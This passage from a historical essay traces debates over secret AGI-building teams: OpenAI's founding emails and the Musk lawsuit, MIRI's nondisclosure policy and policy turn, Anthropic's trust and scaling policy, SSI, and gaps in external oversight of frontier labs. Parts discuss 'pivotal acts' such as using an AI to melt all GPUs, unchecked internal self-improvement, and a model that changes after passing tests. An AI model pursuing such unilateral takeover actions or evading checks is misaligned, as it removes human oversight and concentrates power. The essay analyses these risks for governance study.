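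But two of the founders, Sutskever and Brockman, did object in 2017, although they were afraid of losing Musk's support, and the agreement did not go ahead. Shulman had wanted this kind of readiness to stop. The objection worked partly because nobody had signed anything and AGI was still far away. When Musk told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, they replied that once the company was really on its way to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. A similar objection might therefore achieve much less if it came when the AI was nearly finished.

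Outside pressure may also have helped. Zilis reported that "Holden", presumably Karnofsky, whose organisation was already a large donor to OpenAI, was "irked" by the move towards profit and might give more if it remained a non-profit. Karnofsky, one of the Institute's best-known critics, therefore seems to have had some influence on OpenAI through money rather than through his writing about closed teams.

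### The lawsuit

Musk later sued OpenAI and Altman over the company's move away from its original form. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* replied that Musk had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure was the next step, and that the talks ended when the others refused to give him full control. The emails support much of this, including Musk's wish for control. They also show that Musk told the others to remain a non-profit if they wanted his money, and that Altman said he was still enthusiastic about remaining one.

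A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Two related cases involved Musk's AI business, xAI, which became part of SpaceX. In June a judge in San Francisco dismissed a suit accusing OpenAI of getting an xAI engineer to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). In the other case, which is about competition, Musk's company was still pursuing OpenAI after Apple settled a claim over the use of ChatGPT on the iPhone (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*).

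The trial documents matter more than the verdict for the history of the debate. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* is a running list of the exhibits, which go back to 2015. Lawyers and companies chose what to release, and some passages are blacked out, so an argument missing from the emails may still have come up in conversation. But the founders wrote the emails to one another before they had a court case to win, so the emails are better evidence of what they believed than what they have said since.

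The table compares how well the documents support each link.

| Argument | Laboratory | Document | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible and worth building soon | DeepMind | *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* on Legg and the 2000 talk; *Book Review* on the introduction to Thiel | Fairly strong for personal contact and funding; weak for the claim that the Institute's own plan to build inspired DeepMind |
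| A single closed team should handle the last stage | DeepMind | Mallaby, quoted in *Book review* | Strong that Hassabis believed it; weak that he got it from Yudkowsky |
| Outsiders should check the builders | DeepMind | *Machine learning* on the ethics board | Strong that the founders asked for a board; no documented link to Hibbard or Dai |
| No one company should control AGI | OpenAI | Altman's and Musk's emails of 2015 and 2016 in *OpenAI Email Archives* | Strong as a motive, and as a reaction to DeepMind; no documented link to Hibbard |
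| Openness becomes dangerous as AGI gets closer | OpenAI | Sutskever's email of 2 January 2016 in *OpenAI Email Archives* | Strong that he read Alexander's argument and accepted it; weak that it changed the policy |
| Nobody's good intentions are enough | OpenAI | Sutskever and Brockman's letter of 20 September 2017 in *OpenAI Email Archives* | Strong that they feared it; no documented link to the mailing lists |

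## What became of the closed-team model after 2015?

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, came closest to running a closed team only after most of the early debate was over. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

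MIRI had begun the secret research in 2017, partly to find an alternative to gradient descent, the usual method of training an AI. Gradient descent adjusts a system's numbers a little at a time until the system performs well, without anyone deciding how it will do its job. MIRI wanted an equally general method that would produce systems people could understand from the start. Soares warned that it would not be sorting pictures of cats "anytime soon".

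Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. As an example, he said that at ten he was confused about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was not, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought people were still confused in this way about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

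### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Soares could not tell in advance whether a discovery about safe AI would also help people build dangerous AI. He gave two examples of how it might turn out:

- **Interval arithmetic** replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If the side of a square is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, its area is between 3.61 and 4.41 square metres. This keeps track of errors but doesn't make computers any faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, it should publish them as widely as possible.
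- **Probability theory** cannot recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, publishing them might bring AGI closer.

Soares favoured long delays because it might take five or ten years to find out which kind a discovery was. This is a better argument for secrecy than most earlier ones because it doesn't depend on the team already having something dangerous.

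He also thought that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider publication later. The evidence was the researchers' own impressions, and they had not compared how much they discovered with and without secrecy.

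Finally, Soares thought outsiders would lose little. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's work was at best still at the notebook stage.

In 2013 Dai worried that MIRI's work on logical uncertainty would speed up AGI, but this had not happened by 2018. MIRI had published a theory of logical uncertainty, called logical induction, after taking great care to check that it "wasn't dangerous". According to Soares, no machine-learning researchers were using it in 2018. Two years is too short to rule out a later effect, but the downsides of MIRI's caution had so far outweighed the harm it prevented.

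Soares expected the new policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and he thought it would face most of these problems "in full". Critics had warned the Institute about the same problems years before. He said that MIRI could accept them now because it had more money and no longer considered outreach its main strength.

The policy made MIRI secretive, but it is less clear that MIRI still meant to build the AI. In the *2018 Update*, Soares wanted to pass the finished understanding to whoever would need it, perhaps a well-intentioned project with strong security. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, recalled more ambitious internal discussions of "pivotal acts", single tasks big enough to end the race to build AGI, such as using an AI to melt all the world's graphics processors.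 She said it was unclear how much influence MIRI itself expected to have.

### Was this the promised halt?

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research "to die soon". A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing results. In December 2020 Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the research had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. They thought they were moving too slowly to finish before somebody built AGI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments.

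Oliver Habryka, who had long known MIRI's researchers and had disputed Dai's account of its plans, thought Shulman had predicted this in 2011. In his view, a careful team had tried, found that it couldn't succeed, and decided to "halt, melt, and catch fire".

MIRI deserves some credit for admitting the failure while donors were still giving it millions of dollars, and for skipping a formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled. An organisation that cared mainly about its own survival could have reported steady progress for years, especially since nobody outside could see the work.

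Shulman wanted a readiness to stop, but stopping is much harder when a design works and a rival is close behind. MIRI had no working AI, so nobody was tempted to launch one. It gave up research that was going badly, as many laboratories do. This shows that its leaders could admit failure, but not what they would have done if they had wrongly believed they had succeeded, which was Dai's main worry.

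Secrecy also makes it hard to learn from the failure. Soares didn't know whether the researchers had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. If the theory was wrong, an outside mathematician might have noticed in the first year. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee called a failed research push "absolutely the right bet" although it had produced essentially nothing, and dated it to 2020 and 2021. The employee may be right, but donors would need to see the research to judge.

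### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI had been mainly a research group, but after about two years of looking for a better plan, it put policy and public communication above research in its January 2024 strategy. It wanted the major governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If they wouldn't, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

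According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), this change came about because MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments. The public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected. Even so, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, thought that policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan was worse.

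This brought MIRI close to positions that Yudkowsky had once argued against. In 2003 he challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable rule that would make a safe outcome more likely. MIRI staff have since drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using the safe AI they already have. Yudkowsky and Soares also came to believe that people at their present level of intelligence should leave alignment to enhanced humans, perhaps uploads. Dai had been recommending something similar since 2004.

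Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, did not agree with the new priorities. In a note added to the strategy, she argued that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and laboratories would do more than public campaigns. One commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. This is a good objection to MIRI's pessimism, because people with similar assumptions are likely to miss the same solutions.

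By 2025 the change was complete enough that MIRI (2025) described its governance work as finding ways to "effectively halt the development of superintelligence". In autumn 2026 MIRI was circulating a policy memo on China's willingness to negotiate and giving away 1,000 e-book copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares.

### OpenAI's Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018, seven months before MIRI announced its policy. In it, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It would put more weight on sharing research about safety, policy and standards. Bostrom had recommended a similar distinction in his analysis of openness.

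OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that is happy for its rival to win has little reason to cut corners, so such a promise, if believable, would make the race safer. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival's values were good enough, and it had strong reasons to find fault with them, since its founders had started it because they didn't trust DeepMind.

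OpenAI first withheld a model for safety reasons in February 2019. The model, GPT-2, continued a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so instead of the full model it published a paper and a version about a twelfth the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

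The delay protected the model for about six months. In August two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-sized model, trained using OpenAI's published description. OpenAI had already published what Bostrom would call the idea, even though it held back the data. Many researchers complained that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and GPT-2 now looks harmless. However, a staged release lets people look for problems while the stakes are fairly low, as the gradualists wanted, and OpenAI could have stopped after any of the first three stages.

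Since then OpenAI has kept the weights of most of its leading models private and sold access to the models, though it released the weights of two smaller ones in August 2025. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it gave no details of the model's size or training, citing both safety and "the competitive landscape". The policy resembles the one Sutskever described in his 2016 email, but because OpenAI gave both reasons, it is impossible to tell how much of the secrecy was for safety.

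Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that, at the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that people could assess what the model could do. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July 2026.

### Anthropic's trustees

Dario Amodei, who had questioned the Institute's plans in 2011 and 2013, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its leading models either. It has instead tried to limit what people inside the company can do.

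In September 2023, Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the terms announced then, it would choose a majority of the board by September 2027. Anthropic must also tell the trustees about certain major decisions in advance. One of the first trustees was Paul Christiano, who had argued with Wei Dai about how much philosophy a safe AI would need.

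The trust's main power is to appoint directors. The trustees can't inspect a model and forbid its release, although the directors they choose could vote to do so or replace the chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company chose the first trustees, who would then choose their successors, so the trust was not fully independent at the beginning.

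OpenAI's experience suggests that a board's power to replace a chief executive may be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 the board, which then included Sutskever, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had acted within its legal powers, but it could not run the company without the employees and investors. In 2017 Musk had told the other founders that being able to leave was their greatest power, and the staff used that power to bring Altman back.

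Anthropic's other safeguard is its Responsible Scaling Policy, also from September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous ability, modelled on safety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready. Shulman had wanted a similar readiness to stop, and Anthropic wrote down the conditions beforehand so that outsiders could check them.

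But the company's board could rewrite the policy after consulting the trust. In the third version, in February 2026, Anthropic gave up the general promise to pause on its own. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the world might be less safe. Legg made the same argument to Yudkowsky in 2008, and it may be correct. The argument also means that the promise was weakest in the situation it was meant for, when stopping would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors.

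### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Of the companies that followed, SSI was the closest to the Institute's original plan. It would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing until it was built. The founders said this would insulate the work from short-term commercial pressure and let them "scale in peace".

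According to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, SSI published no research for two years, and for a long time its website had little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion in 2025, although it had no revenue or product.

SSI had just over 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv but had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). That is about 14,000 times the extra $500,000 that the Institute hoped for in 2011. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026), which makes most of the chips for training AI, announced that it had invested in SSI and would help it increase its computing power about tenfold. SSI expected this to take less than 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind,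 is also an investor. A closed team can therefore still exist in 2026, but it needs money and hardware from large companies.

The investors may also have weakened SSI's insulation from commercial pressure. Globes reported estimates that some of them were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. In late August 2026 one investor, Gavin Baker, said that SSI would launch its first language model within days, but Sutskever himself said nothing.

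Sutskever had already become less certain that SSI should wait until its superintelligence was finished before releasing anything. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance. Seeing a powerful AI at work gives the public a chance to notice its faults and prepare for the next one. Goertzel and Karnofsky had made much the same argument against a closed team.

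Globes reported speculation that SSI's model can keep learning by changing its own weights while people use it. Some experts thought this would make it safer. It would also make the model harder to check, because it may change after passing a test.

### Who can check a frontier laboratory in 2026?

In 2012, nobody had the job of examining a powerful AI before its makers released it. Several groups now have that job, but few provide external review in the full sense.

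Private evaluators have the skill to test AI models but depend on the companies for access. For example, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its launch in August 2025 and received information that the public did not have. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this arrangement, to its credit, but a company that can veto a report can block the most damaging findings, and an evaluator that refuses such terms may get no access.

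Governments have their own testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At first, they tested models under voluntary agreements, which companies could decline. The US government went further in 2026. Besides asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, it directed Anthropic to restrict access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about hacking, according to Hiscott and colleagues. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5.

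This is real outside control, and it seems to have worked quickly. But the concern was national security, particularly cyberattacks. A government worried about hackers may not look for an AI that pursues the wrong goals, and it may want some dangerous abilities for itself. Hibbard had feared in 2003 that governments would want AI for military power.

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

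The law's strictest rules apply to models that may pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hibbard's draft rule of 2003 instead set a threshold for computer speed, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A machine running at that speed would need about 317 years to perform 10²⁵ calculations, so Hibbard would have regulated much smaller computers than the Commission does.

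All these checks are weakest for models that a company keeps for its own use. The AI Act covers models that companies place on the European market and exempts research and testing before then. Under its explanatory notes, a model used only for internal processes may also be exempt if those processes are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights in the EU. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, does cover internal use. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk, but the state does not test the models itself.

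This gap matters because a hard takeoff, which the Institute feared, would begin inside a laboratory. A company could use an unreleased model to design a better one and repeat this several times before it had anything to sell. Anthropic's thousands of internal AI agents already do part of this work. The gap would have been widest under SSI's original plan, because the first product that European regulators could examine would have been a finished superintelligence.

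### Dai reopens the argument

In late 2025 Dai returned to his old debate with Yudkowsky in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. MIRI had given up its plan because alignment turned out to be so hard, and a defender might say that nobody could have known this beforehand. Dai argued that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, for reasons that were available at the time:

- The builders would have relied on their own new or disputed philosophy about what is good.
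- A small team could not have been confident that it had found all the hidden dangers.
- The plan would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world.
- Most people would not have agreed to this if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to violate widely held ethical rules.
- The plan encouraged others to join the race and drew attention away from calls to stop it.

Dai's second argument adds the most to what he had said in 2011 and 2013. He called dangers that people have trouble recognising or explaining "illegible" safety problems. To use invented figures, if a design had 20 of these and a superb team had a 95% chance of finding each one, the team would find all 20 only 36% of the time. Even with a 99% chance for each, it would miss at least one almost a fifth of the time, and it could not know that there were 20 to find. Dai concluded that the plan was pointless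 for a cautious team, which would never launch the AI, and that any team willing to launch it would be reckless.

Steven Byrnes volunteered to argue the other side. He accepted that the first four problems were very bad but thought there was "basically no hope" of avoiding them. He argued that if governments built a superintelligence together in a laboratory like CERN, they would still have to rely on disputed philosophy, they could miss hidden dangers, and somebody would still end up with enormous power. He thought a joint project would be fairer, but he expected the result to be no better than if MIRI had built the superintelligence in 2010, and probably much worse.

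Byrnes also said that Dai needed to compare the plan with an alternative, because listing its faults proves little if its supporters already think it is terrible but less bad than every other plan. Dai pointed to his old proposal to raise more geniuses and delay AI in the meantime, but this did not persuade Byrnes.

Byrnes is right that Dai has to compare plans, but Byrnes's comparison depends on the claim that somebody will build a superintelligence whatever anyone does. He thought building one would take ideas more than computing power, which would make it very hard to stop. If it takes enormous computing power, as the best systems of 2026 do, a few governments can find the laboratories and chip factories, and delay is much more practical than he suggests. A joint project would also have more people looking for hidden dangers, as long as it did not select only people who think alike.

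Another commenter thought that a team with a real solution should go ahead if it had "triple quadruple checked" the solution and worked out a fair way to govern the result. Dai answered that nobody had written down such a process, and that speed and secrecy would leave no room for one. He also did not think that destroying all the graphics processors would end the race, because people would start making new ones the next day. He thought it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen far short of working, since otherwise MIRI would have had "a high chance of destroying the world", but he offered no way to test this claim about a machine that nobody built.

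They also disagreed about whose agreement a team would need. Dai thought it wrong to build a philosophical view into an AI if most professional philosophers rejected it. One reader asked what he would say to someone who considered academic philosophy a broken field, but also noticed a weakness in that position. Having good reasons to think everyone else is wrong about a question doesn't necessarily give a person good reasons to trust their own answer.

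Habryka mainly objected that advising whoever builds a powerful AI is not the same as trying to take over the world. He said he gave such advice himself, and that an international ban on superintelligence would also count as a pivotal act. He conceded that some alternatives people had argued against in 2011, such as enhancing human intelligence, now looked much more promising.

### Did the warnings speed up the race?

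Byrnes, the commenter who separated MIRI's plan to build an AI from its publicity campaign, thought there was a strong case, at least at first sight, that the campaign had brought superintelligence closer. It had also helped create the field of alignment research. He had mixed feelings about whether the campaign was worthwhile, but tended to think that people should hear about something that might kill them.

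This is awkward for Dai as well as for MIRI, because in 2004 he asked the Institute to do more to publicise the dangers of unsafe AI. If publicity drew in DeepMind and OpenAI, following his advice might have drawn them in sooner. The history of DeepMind's founding supports Byrnes's distinction fairly well.

Dai has a better case that the plan crowded out other ideas, though the evidence is slight. He suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building a Friendly AI was one reason interest in human enhancement faded after 2011, but admitted he had no direct evidence. Another participant in the discussion remembered several recent conversations in which people assumed that MIRI was already working on enhancement and that nobody else needed to.

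MIRI has now dropped the plan and expanded the campaign, which Byrnes thought was more likely to have accelerated AI. A warning that superintelligence would be powerful enough to kill everyone may still persuade some governments to build it first. But the companies MIRI wants to stop already know what they are trying to build, so the campaign probably reveals less than it did in 2000 or 2010, when the future founders of DeepMind were in the audience.
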